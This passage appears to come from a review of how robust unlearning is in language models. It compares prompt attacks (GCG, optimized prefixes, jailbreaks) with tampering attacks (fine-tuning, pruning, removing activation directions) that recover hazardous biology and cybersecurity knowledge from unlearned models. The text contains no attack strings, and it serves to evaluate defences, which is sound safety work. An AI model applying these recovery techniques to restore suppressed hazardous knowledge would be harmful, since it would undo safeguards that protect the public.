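In September 2026, Reisizadeh and colleagues described a method that simulates an attacker who reads the model's activations. They first trained probes, here small decoders, to reconstruct forgotten answers from the activations at individual layers. The probes recovered answers that the unlearned models no longer output. On WMDP-Bio, they worked particularly well against RMU, although earlier tests with simpler probes had found almost nothing in RMU models.

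Their method, Probe-Adversarial Representation Suppression (PARS), adds such probes to the training:

total loss = NPO loss + α × retain loss − β × average probe loss

The probes are trained to minimize their loss by recovering as much of the forget set as they can. Because of the minus sign, the model is trained to increase that same loss. In effect, PARS penalizes the model for any forget-set information that the best available probe can still recover.

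Reisizadeh and colleagues then tested the models with GCG. They optimized a single suffix on part of the forget set, added it to other forget-set questions, and used ROUGE-L to measure how much the responses overlapped with the correct answers. Lower scores mean less leakage. They used TOFU with a one-billion-parameter Llama model, and MUSE-News, a benchmark of news articles, with Llama-2-7B. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), a defense against fine-tuning, trains the model to stay unlearned when its weights change slightly.

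| Model | TOFU, after GCG | MUSE-News, after GCG |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.306 | 0.175 |
| Gradient difference | 0.260 | 0.170 |
| NPO | 0.219 | 0.113 |
| SimNPO | 0.237 | 0.109 |
| RMU | 0.241 | – |
| NPO with SAM | – | 0.096 |
| PARS | 0.198 | 0.093 |

PARS has the lowest score on both benchmarks, but the margins are small. On MUSE-News, its score is only 0.003 below SAM's. The paper gives no ROUGE-L scores for the same questions without the suffix, so readers can't calculate how much GCG recovered from any of the models, or tell whether it recovered anything. Even the models that had not unlearned anything scored only 0.306 and 0.175, so either the attack was weak or ROUGE-L missed many correct answers.

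The attack is also the kind that first failed against RMU. It uses a suffix to try to make the target tokens more probable, and doesn't compare the model's activations with the original model's. PARS changes the activations in several intermediate layers, so it too could mask the gradient. The RMU score in the same experiment already has this problem. An attack designed for PARS would search for a prefix that restores the original activations at the layers where the probes had been.

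PARS was also tested against repeated sampling, an attack it was not trained on. Over 64 responses to each question, the PARS model leaked 73.7% of the TOFU answers, compared with 75.9% for NPO and 84.3% before unlearning. According to the paper's introduction, PARS reduces this leakage by 82.7%, but the paper's results show a reduction of only about 13% from the original model. On MUSE-News, leakage was 80.6% with PARS, 90.9% with NPO and 96.4% before unlearning. SAM, which trains against changes to the weights, lowered NPO's figure to 83.3%. Both defenses helped somewhat against an attack they had not trained on, but the models still leaked most of the answers after enough attempts.

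## Whether prompts recover as much as fine-tuning

Optimized prefixes brought some unlearned models close to their original scores but barely affected others. When a prompt fails, the knowledge may be gone, or the search may have missed a prompt that would recover it. A tampering attack on the same model can help show which is true. In most direct comparisons, a short round of fine-tuning recovered far more than the best prompt did, so either the prompts had missed knowledge that was still in the weights or the model had relearned it during fine-tuning.

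### Eleven attacks on 65 models

Che and colleagues ran the largest direct comparison, attacking each of 65 models in eleven ways. The models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct saved during training with eight unlearning methods, plus the TAR developers' own model.

Five of the attacks change only the prompt: GCG, AutoPrompt, BEAST (a form of beam search), the universal version of PAIR, and a prompt the researchers wrote by hand.

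The other six attacks tamper with the model. Two add a small optimized change to the activations, either at the model's input or at layer 5. A pruning attack deletes the 15% of weights that contribute least to the model's activations. The last three fine-tune the model by training all its weights on biology papers, low-rank adapters on biology papers, or adapters on Wikipedia text.

The table gives the highest WMDP-Bio score from each group of attacks, for the version of each model with the best balance of forgetting and general ability.

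| Model | Plain query | Best prompt | Recovery fraction | Best tampering | Recovery fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 70% | 75% | – | 71% | – |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 4% | 67% | 93% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 18% | 57% | 70% |
| RMU with LAT | 32% | 39% | 18% | 64% | 84% |
| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 2% | 65% | 88% |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 30% | 71% | 102% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 5% | 66% | 91% |
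| TAR | 28% | 29% | 2% | 36% | 19% |
| PB&J | 31% | 32% | 3% | 64% | 85% |

Tampering recovered more from every model than prompting did. For gradient difference, RepNoise, representation rerouting and PB&J, the best of five prompts beat the plain query by only one or two points, which is within sampling error. Tampering recovered at least 85% of what these models had lost. A general improvement in test-taking can't explain this recovery, because tampering raised the base model's score by only one point.

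The comparison was also somewhat unfair to fine-tuning, because the prompt searches used multiple-choice questions from the benchmark itself, while the fine-tuning attacks used only running text.

TAR was the exception, as only one of nine fine-tuning runs had much effect on it. But the model was so damaged that it might have failed the questions after fine-tuning even if it still contained the knowledge.

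On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks (one on all the weights and one on adapters) did at least as well as the best of the five prompts. The researchers then repeated the comparison with an attack that the UK AI Security Institute had kept private. Among the researchers, only those affiliated with the institute knew how it worked, so it could stand in for a prompt attack that nobody has published yet. Fine-tuning matched or beat the private attack on 60 of the 65 models.

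These counts overstate the strength of the evidence. Eight versions from one training run have much in common, so the evidence is closer to eight independent cases than to 65, and all the models came from the same base model. The result supports using fine-tuning as a cautious estimate of what prompts could recover, but the exceptions show that it isn't a guaranteed upper limit.

### Computing cost

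Fine-tuning also took less computation than the strongest prompt searches. Che and colleagues measured computation by counting forward passes, in which the model processes an input, and backward passes, which compute gradients.

| Attack | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 5,120–25,600 | 10–50 |
| AutoPrompt | 2,560–12,800 | 10–50 |
| PAIR | 1,920 | 0 |
| BEAST | 630 | 0 |
| Changes to activations | 600 | 600 |
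| Pruning | 224 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning | 1–16 | 1–16 |

The table exaggerates the difference in compute, because one fine-tuning pass can cover a batch of long texts. The smallest run processed 64 texts of up to 512 tokens each, or up to about 33,000 tokens in total. A backward pass takes roughly twice as much compute as a forward pass, so the run took about as much compute as a forward pass over 98,000 tokens. If a test question with its attack string is 150 tokens long, the shortest GCG search processes 768,000 tokens. In this comparison, the search therefore took about eight times as much compute as fine-tuning, rather than thousands of times as much.

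The paper's abstract states that 16 steps of fine-tuning are enough to undo the unlearning, but the paper also lists runs of 25 and 50 steps on 400 texts. Some of the best tampering scores may come from these longer runs, which use about as much compute as a short GCG search. But even a single training step on 64 harmless biology papers raised the WMDP-Bio score by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods.

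### When prompts come close

The gap was smaller when Łucki and colleagues attacked Zephyr-7B. They compared their optimized prefixes with fine-tuning on five texts from the forget set or ten from a retain set of harmless biology papers. The table shows WMDP-Bio scores, with recovery fractions in parentheses. The base model scored 64.4%.

| Attack | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
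| Plain query | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Optimized prefix | 53.9% (70%) | 46.0% (47%) | 49.0% (58%) |
| Fine-tuning, five forget examples | 62.4% (94%) | 47.4% (51%) | 57.3% (81%) |
| Fine-tuning, ten retain examples | 61.6% (92%) | 52.7% (66%) | 57.0% (80%) |

For NPO, the prefix did about as well as fine-tuning on five forget examples, since the 1.4-point difference is within sampling error. But the results were close more because there was so little fine-tuning than because the prefix was strong. Fine-tuning on ten retain examples beat the prefix by almost seven points, and fine-tuning on 1,000 restored all three models completely.

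Fine-tuning had a larger advantage over the prefixes on the cybersecurity questions, where the base model scored 42.6%. Fine-tuning on five forget examples brought the RMU model to 41.7% and the NPO model to 40.0%, compared with 35.3% and 37.0% for the prefixes.

The fine-tuning results don't compare RMU and NPO fairly, because Łucki and colleagues trained the RMU model on plain text but trained the NPO and refusal models on multiple-choice versions of the same material. The RMU model recovered more even though its training data did not resemble the test.

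Prompts came closest to the base model in WMDP++, where optimized prefixes recovered 79% of the lost biology score from a SimNPO version of Llama-3-8B and 84% from an OrthoGrad version. Diamant and colleagues did not fine-tune any of the models, so the gap between prompting and fine-tuning is unknown. It can't be very large, because a fine-tuning attack that fully restored the base score would beat the prefixes by nine points for SimNPO and seven for OrthoGrad.

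In contrast, no prompt that Che and colleagues tried recovered more than 30%. Several differences between the attacks could explain this:

- **Search effort.** GCG normally computes one gradient per step, so 10 to 50 backward passes suggest searches of only 10 to 50 steps. RMU's developers had used 2,500 steps in their unsuccessful attack. Che and colleagues also generally report the average result of their gradient-guided attacks, while an attacker would keep the best string.
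- **Objective.** Unlike the other two studies, Che and colleagues did not reward a prompt for matching the base model's activations.
- **Reference model.** Without that matching, an attack needs only the unlearned model, so it is closer to what an outsider could do.

WMDP++ and Che and colleagues also tested different unlearning methods, with only RMU and ELM in common. For ELM on Llama, the WMDP++ prefix recovered more than Che and colleagues' best prompt (44% versus 30%), but for RMU it recovered less (7% versus 18%). The highest recoveries in WMDP++ were on models unlearned with NPO, SimNPO and OrthoGrad, which Che and colleagues did not test.

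It is therefore unclear how much of the large gap for methods such as representation rerouting comes from weak prompt searches. Che and colleagues have released 64 of their models, so other researchers could test this by attacking them with a longer search that matches activations.

### Recovery or new learning

Unlike a prompt, fine-tuning can add knowledge to the weights, so if an attacker trains the model on the hazardous material itself, a higher score might reflect new learning rather than recovered knowledge. This objection is strong when the training data contain the answers to the test. For example, the relearning test in *UnlearningSoup* (2026) retrains the model on the whole forget set for one pass, so a model that had truly lost the material could learn some of it back.

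The objection is much weaker for the smallest attacks. Five forget texts raised the RMU model's score by 32.5 points, or about 414 more correct answers. These texts were abstracts of research papers, and five abstracts could not contain the answers to hundreds of varied questions. Ten harmless papers had almost the same effect. Che and colleagues ran a single training step on harmless papers, which added more than 300 correct answers for most methods.

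*Beyond Forgetting* (2026) provides further evidence from models unlearned with variants of representation misdirection. Fine-tuning on a few texts from the biology forget set, or on related texts, also restored the models' knowledge of cybersecurity, and fine-tuning on cybersecurity texts restored their knowledge of biology. Biology texts don't contain cybersecurity knowledge, so the training must have disabled a suppression that the two subjects shared.

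Fine-tuning on unrelated text failed in the same experiments. Łucki and colleagues succeeded with retain examples they call unrelated, but these were biology papers, which may have been close enough in subject to the forget set to activate whatever RMU had changed. Training on them could then teach the model to process such text normally again. Harmless data can be enough to reverse unlearning, but it may need to resemble the forget set.

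Some forms of tampering involve no training. Łucki and colleagues recorded the activations of the base model and the unlearned model on the same hazardous prompts, then averaged the difference at each layer to get one direction per layer. While the model answered questions, they removed each activation's component along its layer's direction. The RMU model's score rose to 64.7%, as high as the base model's. They used the same directions for all 1,273 questions, so the directions could not have supplied the answers.

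This version of the attack used the base model to find the directions. When the researchers instead compared the unlearned model's own activations on hazardous and ordinary questions, RMU still reached 54.6%. They also deleted the 0.9% of RMU's weights that seemed to matter only for hazardous text, which raised its score to 54.0%. Deleting weights is unlikely to add knowledge of virology, so the unlearned model probably still had it.

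The evidence for NPO is less complete. Removing directions raised its score to 45.1% and deleting weights raised it to 40.4%, both well above the plain-query score of 29.5%, so the model still had part of the knowledge. These attacks did not recover the rest, so new learning is harder to rule out for that part.

### Retraining on some facts and testing on others

To separate recovery from new learning, Deeb and Roger retrained the model on facts unrelated to those in the test. The model had unlearned both sets of facts, so retraining on one set might undo a general suppression of unlearned facts, but it could not teach the model the facts in the test.

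They used three sets of facts from pretraining: the years of twentieth-century events, MMLU questions from different subject areas, and WMDP questions. Many WMDP questions depend on the same information, so they removed the overlapping ones. For each set, they retrained on 628 questions and tested on 157, then repeated this with a different test group. To unlearn the facts, they tried gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers. To keep the models useful, they considered only versions that had lost at most 5% of their accuracy on other material.

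Deeb and Roger report the unlearned model's accuracy as a share of the original model's after the same retraining. Retraining both models is a good control because any general benefit of practice raises both scores. However, this recovery rate does not subtract the 25% a model could score by guessing. If the original model scored 70% after retraining, a model that only guessed would still have a recovery rate of 36%. Deeb and Roger found a recovery rate of at least 88% for pretrained facts. At 88%, the unlearned model would score about 62%. Measured from the guessing rate, the recovery is 81%, which is still most of the knowledge.

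Retraining recovered much of the unlearned information even after RMU was applied to the event dates so strongly that accuracy on other material fell to 25%.

With the random birthdays, retraining had recovered almost nothing after gradient difference or training on wrong answers. The information may have been gone, or retraining may have failed to recover it. To test the second possibility, Deeb and Roger built a model that they knew still held the information. They taught it birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, until it answered 98% correctly. They then froze those layers and applied gradient difference to the second half. They also made the model keep other people's birthdays, so that it could not just suppress all birthdays. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining brought it back to 83%.

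The method can therefore recover birthdays that gradient difference has hidden, at least in this artificial model. This makes its failure in the ordinary birthday experiment better evidence that the information was gone. Deeb and Roger caution that the attack might still fail if a model hid each fact in a different place, because uncovering some facts would not uncover the others.

### Relearning after many deletion requests

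The largest reported gap between prompts and fine-tuning is in Xu, Yue and colleagues' *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2026). They used gradient ascent to make Yi-6B forget arXiv abstracts and GitHub code over 100 successive requests. Accuracy on the forget set fell from 78.9% to zero. Paraphrases, a jailbreak and a prompt with five worked examples each raised it to at most 0.03%, but fine-tuning on the forget set restored it to 78.2%.

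Most of this gap probably comes from the state of the attacked model. Even under slightly gentler training, gradient ascent reduced accuracy on the retain set too, from 65.5% to 6.2%, so the attacked model had almost certainly collapsed. An ordinary prompt is unlikely to repair such a model. Xu and colleagues also did not try optimized strings.

They also varied the source and amount of fine-tuning text. The amounts in the table are relative to the size of the forget set.

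| Amount of text | Forget set | Retain set | Unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 10% | 67.3% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 30% | 75.8% | 11.2% | 6.5% |
| 60% | 77.1% | 45.2% | 38.8% |
| 100% | 79.2% | 75.9% | 65.7% |

Unrelated text eventually restored most of the accuracy, though it contained none of the forgotten material. However, a collapsed model has also lost its general ability to predict text. If accuracy here means correctly predicting the next token, much of the gain could come from relearning ordinary English and code, since even a model that had never seen the forget set would get many tokens right. The table doesn't include such a model for comparison, so we can't tell from it how much of the gain came from recovering the forgotten material.

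Fine-tuning on the forget set also shows signs of new learning. In one experiment with a version of NPO, accuracy rose from 78.9% before unlearning to 83.8% after relearning. Xu and colleagues suggest that unlearning may strengthen the features connected with the forgotten data. A simpler possibility is that extra training on the test material raised accuracy. Giving the base model the same extra training would help decide between these explanations.

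Unlearning was harder to reverse when gradient difference was combined with WAGLE, which changes only the weights that most affect the forget set. On Yi-6B, this method reduced accuracy from 78.9% to 37.8% on the forget set and from 65.5% to 55.9% on the retain set. Fine-tuning on half of the retain set then raised forget-set accuracy to only 46.9%, a recovery fraction of 22%. In a stronger version, fine-tuning on unrelated text recovered 7%, and tests on Qwen and Llama models gave 16% and 21%.

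Xu and colleagues call this "seemingly irreversible" forgetting. It is the best sign so far that unlearning can withstand some fine-tuning without destroying the model, although the losses on the retain set are not small. But they report no attempt to reverse it with texts from the forget set, a tenth of which was enough to restore performance in their main experiments. So the knowledge may be gone, or harmless text may be too weak to bring it back.

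### What the scores mean for closed and open models

For a closed model that users can access only through text, the best prompt score is a lower bound on what an attacker could recover. The fine-tuning score helps show how much higher the true figure might be. With representation rerouting, for example, the best prompt reached 28% and the best tampering attack 66%. A provider would know from this that nearly all the knowledge was still in the model, but not whether any prompt could recover it. The OrthoGrad version of Llama is a reason for caution, because it resisted ordinary prompts but not an optimized prefix.

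A low score after fine-tuning would be more reassuring, as long as the model still worked normally. None of the eight methods that Che and colleagues compared achieved both.

If a developer publishes the weights, the prompt score is a poor measure of the risk, because an attacker can fine-tune the model. Even the fine-tuning score is only a lower bound, since an attacker can train for longer, use better data or try more settings. RepNoise is meant to resist harmful fine-tuning, but when Deeb and Roger searched more widely for training settings, they recovered as much from a RepNoise model as they did by fine-tuning the original.

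For open weights, it also matters less whether fine-tuning uncovers old knowledge or teaches it again, because the attacker ends up with the same model either way. Unlearning can still slow the attacker down, and the natural comparison is with a model that never had the knowledge. By that standard RMU adds little, since the RMU model in *Beyond Data Filtering* relearned the material at least seven times as fast as such a model learned it.

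## Whether different attacks rank the methods alike

Published results give little support for the idea that the unlearning method that best resists prompts also best resists fine-tuning. They don't clearly refute it either, because most comparisons cover fewer than ten methods and use attacks of unequal strength. If the idea is true, a developer can use either kind of attack to choose between methods.

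### Rank correlation across eight methods

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two orderings agree. A tester ranks the methods once for each attack, giving rank 1 to the lowest score after the attack. Methods that tie share the average of their places. The coefficient ρ is the ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks. It is 1 if the orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and close to 0 if they are unrelated. When there are no ties,

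ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² ÷ (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of methods and d is the difference between a method's two ranks. The table ranks the eight methods that Che and colleagues attacked, using the highest WMDP-Bio score from each group of attacks.

| Method | Best prompt | Rank | Best tampering | Rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 27% | 1 | 67% | 7 | 36 |
| Representation rerouting | 28% | 2 | 66% | 6 | 16 |
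| TAR | 29% | 3 | 36% | 1 | 4 |
| RepNoise | 30% | 4 | 65% | 5 | 1 |
| PB&J | 32% | 5 | 64% | 3.5 | 2.25 |
| RMU | 34% | 6 | 57% | 2 | 16 |
| ELM | 38% | 7 | 71% | 8 | 1 |
| RMU with LAT | 39% | 8 | 64% | 3.5 | 20.25 |

The last column adds up to 96.5, so the formula gives 1 − 579/504, or −0.15. Correlating the ranks directly, which handles the tie exactly, gives −0.16. The coefficient is −0.23 if we exclude gradient difference and TAR, whose models could barely converse.

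Resistance to prompts therefore did not predict resistance to tampering in this comparison, but eight methods are too few for a strong conclusion. Two unrelated rankings of eight methods would have a rank correlation above 0.7 or below −0.7 about one time in twenty.

Many of the ranks also depend on small differences in score. Four methods scored between 27% and 30% after prompts, and five scored between 64% and 67% after tampering. Treating each of those groups as a tie, along with the groups at 32–34% and 38–39% after prompts, reverses the coefficient's sign and gives 0.41. Ranking the methods by recovery fraction instead of final score gives 0.33.

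Comparisons between individual pairs of methods provide firmer evidence. Representation rerouting beat RMU by six points under prompt attacks but lost to it by nine under tampering. Chance does not easily explain this reversal, because both gaps are more than three standard errors. Nor does general damage to the models, because both could still converse well.

### Why the correlations across 65 models are higher

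Che and colleagues also found that, across all 65 of their models, the gains from the five prompt attacks correlated with one another at 0.78 to 0.97. The tampering attacks correlated less strongly, both with one another and with the prompt attacks.

The gains from any two attacks can correlate highly across these models even if the attacks rank the methods differently, because the collection mixes early and late versions from each method's training run. An early version has lost little knowledge, so no attack can recover much from it, while a later version has more to recover. The invented numbers below give an example.

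| Version | Gain from attack 1 | Gain from attack 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Method A, early | 1 | 2 |
| Method A, middle | 6 | 9 |
| Method A, late | 11 | 16 |
| Method B, early | 2 | 1 |
| Method B, middle | 8 | 7 |
| Method B, late | 14 | 12 |

The correlation between the two attacks is 0.88, but at every stage of training, method A looks more resistant under attack 1 and method B under attack 2. Testing whether the attacks rank the methods alike would require comparing versions that had unlearned equally, which the 64 released models should make possible.

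The five prompt attacks are also similar. Each adds one universal string or instruction to the question, and none uses many-shot examples or translation.

The researchers also used principal component analysis to look for a few combinations of attacks that account for most of the variation between models. Three combinations explained 89% of it. If the 11 attacks were unrelated and varied equally, any three would explain only about 27%, so the attacks seem to exploit some of the same weaknesses.

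However, the first component mainly separated fine-tuning on biology papers from all the other attacks. Fine-tuning also produced much larger gains than prompts did. The paper describes centering the gains but not rescaling them, so the 89% may mostly reflect differences in fine-tuning, and disagreements between prompts may fall in the remaining 11%.

The analysis also gave more weight to models with high unlearning scores, so gradient difference and TAR had little influence on its result. A rank correlation, by contrast, weights every method equally.

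Tampering attacks also differ from one another. In the same data, pruning and fine-tuning on Wikipedia text behaved much like the prompt attacks that use no gradients. The results of fine-tuning all the weights and fine-tuning adapters resembled each other less than the results of prompt attacks and changes to activations did.

In their benchmark of twelve methods, Fan and colleagues also found that the type of fine-tuning matters. NPO and related methods generally better resisted retraining on part of the forget set, while RMU and related methods better resisted fine-tuning on unrelated tasks. Resistance to jailbreak prompts was more closely related to resistance to retraining on the forget set than to resistance to unrelated fine-tuning. This is hard to reconcile with the grouping that Che and colleagues found, in which fine-tuning on Wikipedia text was closer to prompting than fine-tuning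 on biology papers was. One reason may be that their data mixed early and late versions.

Tampering attacks can still help predict how well prompts will work. Che and colleagues used four attacks to predict the highest score from any prompt. The correlation between predicted and actual results rose from 0.77 to 0.83 when the four included tampering attacks. Such predictions can help a developer estimate the risk for one model, but they don't show which unlearning method is best.

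The predictions did not generalize well to another test of biology knowledge, from the UK AI Security Institute. After controlling for each model's WMDP-Bio score, most tampering results were only weakly related to scores on that test.

### The reversal between RMU and NPO

Two studies used optimized prefixes to attack RMU and NPO versions of Zephyr-7B and reached opposite conclusions on biology. The table shows the scores with the prefix.

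| Study and questions | RMU | NPO |
|---|---|---|
| Łucki and colleagues, biology | 53.9% | 46.0% |
| Łucki and colleagues, biology in chat format | 51.4% | 49.4% |
| Łucki and colleagues, cybersecurity | 35.3% | 37.0% |
| Łucki and colleagues, cybersecurity in chat format | 33.0% | 36.0% |
| Diamant and colleagues, biology | 36.4% | 51.7% |
| Diamant and colleagues, cybersecurity | 31.0% | 36.8% |

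NPO's advantage in the first study is clear only for biology questions in plain text. The two-point gaps in the second and third rows are within sampling error. On cybersecurity, RMU had the lower score in both studies, though in the first study it also started from a lower plain-query score. NPO did slightly better there by recovery fraction, at 43% compared with 51% for RMU.

Most of the reversal on biology comes from the difference between the two attacks on RMU. NPO was 7.9 points better than RMU in the first study and 15.3 points worse in the second, a swing of 23.2 points. The two attacks' results on the same public RMU model differed by 17.5 points, which is three-quarters of the swing. The base scores differed by only 1.5 points, so they explain little of it.

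The other quarter comes from NPO, where both the attack and the model differed. Łucki and colleagues trained their own NPO model on multiple-choice questions that a GPT-4 model had written from the hazardous papers, and used harmless questions and ordinary conversations to preserve other abilities. This training closely resembled the WMDP test, which may have made the correct option especially hard to recover in that format.

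Diamant and colleagues used an NPO model released by other researchers. It scored 16 points below the base model on MMLU, compared with a loss of 6 points in the first study. The released model was easier to attack even though it had lost more general ability.

The highest known scores are 53.9% for the public RMU model and 51.7% for the released NPO model. The difference is about one standard error, so the two are effectively tied. The NPO model that Łucki and colleagues trained resisted attacks better than either, but this is evidence more about that model than about NPO in general.

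Results from other prompts are mixed. RMU resisted better than NPO when Pan and Wang asked Llama models to reconsider their answers, but much worse when Peleg and colleagues asked indirectly about the *Challenger* disaster.

Łucki and colleagues' results are a counterexample to the low correlation across the eight methods. They compared three models under four attacks on biology: an optimized prefix, fine-tuning, deleting weights and removing directions from the activations. Under every attack, the NPO model was the most resistant, followed by refusal training and then RMU. Two random orderings of three models would match one time in six, so one agreement between prompting and fine-tuning is only modest evidence. It does suggest that a prompt search adapted to the unlearning method can rank models more like tampering does.

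A fifth technique, the logit lens, gave a different order. It treats the activations at an intermediate layer as the model's final activations and reads off the most probable answer. The best layer gave 31.8% for RMU, 38.6% for NPO and 48.2% for refusal training. RMU probably scored lowest because its noise hides the answer from the later layers. A weak prompt search could favor RMU for a similar reason, since it would rank methods by how well they hide knowledge from the search.

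### The same methods on two base models

WMDP++ tested five methods on both Llama-3-8B and Zephyr-7B. The table shows each model's highest biology score from the plain query, the two scripted dialogues and the optimized prefix.

| Method | Llama | Rank | Zephyr | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.1% | 1 | 36.4% | 1 |
| ELM | 49.1% | 2 | 54.1% | 5 |
| NPO | 54.2% | 3 | 51.7% | 4 |
| SimNPO | 60.1% | 4 | 45.6% | 2 |
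| OrthoGrad | 62.5% | 5 | 47.4% | 3 |

The squared rank differences add up to 18, so ρ = 1 − 108/120 = 0.1. The rankings agree only on RMU, and they put the other four methods in nearly opposite orders (ρ = −0.8). RMU ranks first on Zephyr only under the weaker of the two attacks on that model. With the 53.9% from Łucki and colleagues, it would fall to fourth, and the correlation for all five methods would also be −0.8.

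ELM drops from second place on Llama to last on Zephyr, but its score changes by only five points. SimNPO and OrthoGrad change more, scoring about 15 points lower on Zephyr than on Llama. Ranks don't show the size of these changes. SimNPO's second place on Zephyr is also misleading, because SimNPO had forgotten less than any other method before the attack.

General ability doesn't explain the whole change. ELM and OrthoGrad had almost identical MMLU scores on Llama (53.9% and 53.8%) and on Zephyr (52.8% and 52.7%), but ELM was 13 points better than OrthoGrad on Llama and 7 points worse on Zephyr.

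However, Diamant and colleagues used released versions of RMU, NPO and SimNPO on Zephyr but trained their own on Llama, so the changed order may come partly from their training settings and not only from the base model. This affects ELM's scores less, because they used the developers' released weights for it on both base models.

The rankings agreed more closely on the cybersecurity questions (ρ = 0.7). But SimNPO, OrthoGrad and ELM were within a point of one another on Zephyr, and the Llama RMU model scored near chance on almost every subject. With only five methods, unrelated rankings could easily produce a correlation of 0.7.

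### How well each type of prompt separates the methods

An attack can also rank the methods only if their scores differ enough to tell them apart. The next table gives the gap, in percentage points, between the highest and lowest biology scores of the five WMDP++ methods under each type of attack. For worked examples and dialogues, each method's score is its best across the versions tried.

| Attack | Llama | Llama without ELM | Zephyr | Zephyr without ELM |
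|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples | 14 | 2 | 31 | 4 |
| Scripted dialogues | 1 | 1 | 27 | 6 |
| Optimized prefix | 34 | 34 | 15 | 15 |

Worked examples and dialogues mainly separate ELM from the other methods, and on Llama the dialogues give similar results for all five methods. Only the optimized prefix gives a spread of results across the methods on both base models.

If the methods were ranked by their dialogue scores, most of the places would be due to chance. On Zephyr, NPO had the lowest score under dialogues (27.2%) and the highest under the optimized prefix (51.7%). The rank correlation between these two attacks is −0.3. NPO's low dialogue score mostly shows that scripted conversation was a poor way to recover what NPO had suppressed.

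### Rankings on TOFU

Rankings on TOFU have been more stable when researchers only reworded the questions. *BLADE* (Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee, 2026) introduced a method that raises a model's uncertainty about forget-set text, but only up to a set level. The paper compared this method with others on one- and three-billion-parameter Llama models, using forget sets of three sizes. It reported that rankings on paraphrased and otherwise altered questions were consistent with those from the ordinary test.

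Their scores for seven methods support this. The rank correlation between the two tests is 0.89 or higher in all six combinations of model and forget set, and exactly 1 in one of them. RMU's rank changes most, moving up two places in three of the six combinations.

This agreement is less impressive because both scores include the same measure of general ability, so a collapsed model ranks low on each. Gradient ascent, for example, scored zero on both tests with the largest forget set because it had destroyed the model. The methods had also unlearned to very different degrees, and a method that has barely unlearned will do badly on almost any test. On the smaller Llama model, SimNPO's answers still overlapped heavily with the correct ones before any rewording, with ROUGE-L scores of about 0.74.

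RMU and NPO also did not keep the same relative order under jailbreak prompts. The researchers tried two jailbreak prompts on the smaller Llama model and counted a response as successful if its ROUGE-L score was above 0.5.

| Share of authors to forget | RMU | NPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 26.3% | 22.5% |
| 5% | 24.5% | 13.0% |
| 10% | 10.9% | 2.0% |

NPO had a lower success rate than RMU every time. On the paraphrase score for the same models, RMU tied with NPO once and beat it twice. The general-ability term contributes to this difference, because RMU preserved more ability than NPO with the two larger forget sets.

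Toufikuzzaman and colleagues also ran 200 steps of GCG against each model, but tested the suffixes on only 25 questions, so each success changes the rate by 4 points. With the smallest forget set, the suffix succeeded on 16% of questions for RMU and 20% for NPO, a difference of one question.

The suffix seems to have recovered little from most models. With that forget set, average ROUGE-L was lower after the attack than on the ordinary questions for every method except BLADE, where it rose from 0.04 to 0.08. The two averages cover slightly different sets of questions, but the attack probably disrupted most models' answers more than it improved them.

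Methods that have forgotten equally well in one language can rank differently under translation. In the benchmark by Skow and colleagues, RMU tied with SimNPO when only the question was in another language, but fell behind it when the answer was too. A ranking of the methods therefore has to specify both the question and answer languages.

### How to report a ranking

The following procedure would avoid most of these problems:

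1. Save several versions of each unlearned model and compare those with similar general ability, measured both by a broad test and by harmless questions close to the forgotten subject. Report the plain-query scores as well, because a method can preserve ability simply by unlearning very little. If no versions match on both ability and forgetting, plot one against the other for each method.

2. Use several types of attack, including rewording, worked examples from different subjects, dialogue, translation and optimized prefixes. Run at least one fine-tuning attack on the same models. Publish the order under each attack before combining them into a worst case, and include the plain query in that worst case.

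3. Give every method the same search effort, meaning the same computation, number of starting points and number of prompts tried. Adapt the search to each method within that budget. An attack that compares activations at the wrong layers may be much weaker against one method than another, even if both searches run for equally long.

4. Put an interval around each score and each difference between methods. One way is to draw a new sample of test questions at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and recalculate every method's score on that sample. After a thousand repetitions, the tester can report how often each method beat each of the others. Repeating the unlearning and the attack from different random starts covers variation that resampling the questions misses.

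5. Give methods the same place when the data can't separate them. In the WMDP++ biology results for Llama, SimNPO's 60.1% and OrthoGrad's 62.5% should share last place.

6. Name the base model and the subject alongside the ranking, and repeat the comparison on a second base model before recommending a method in general.
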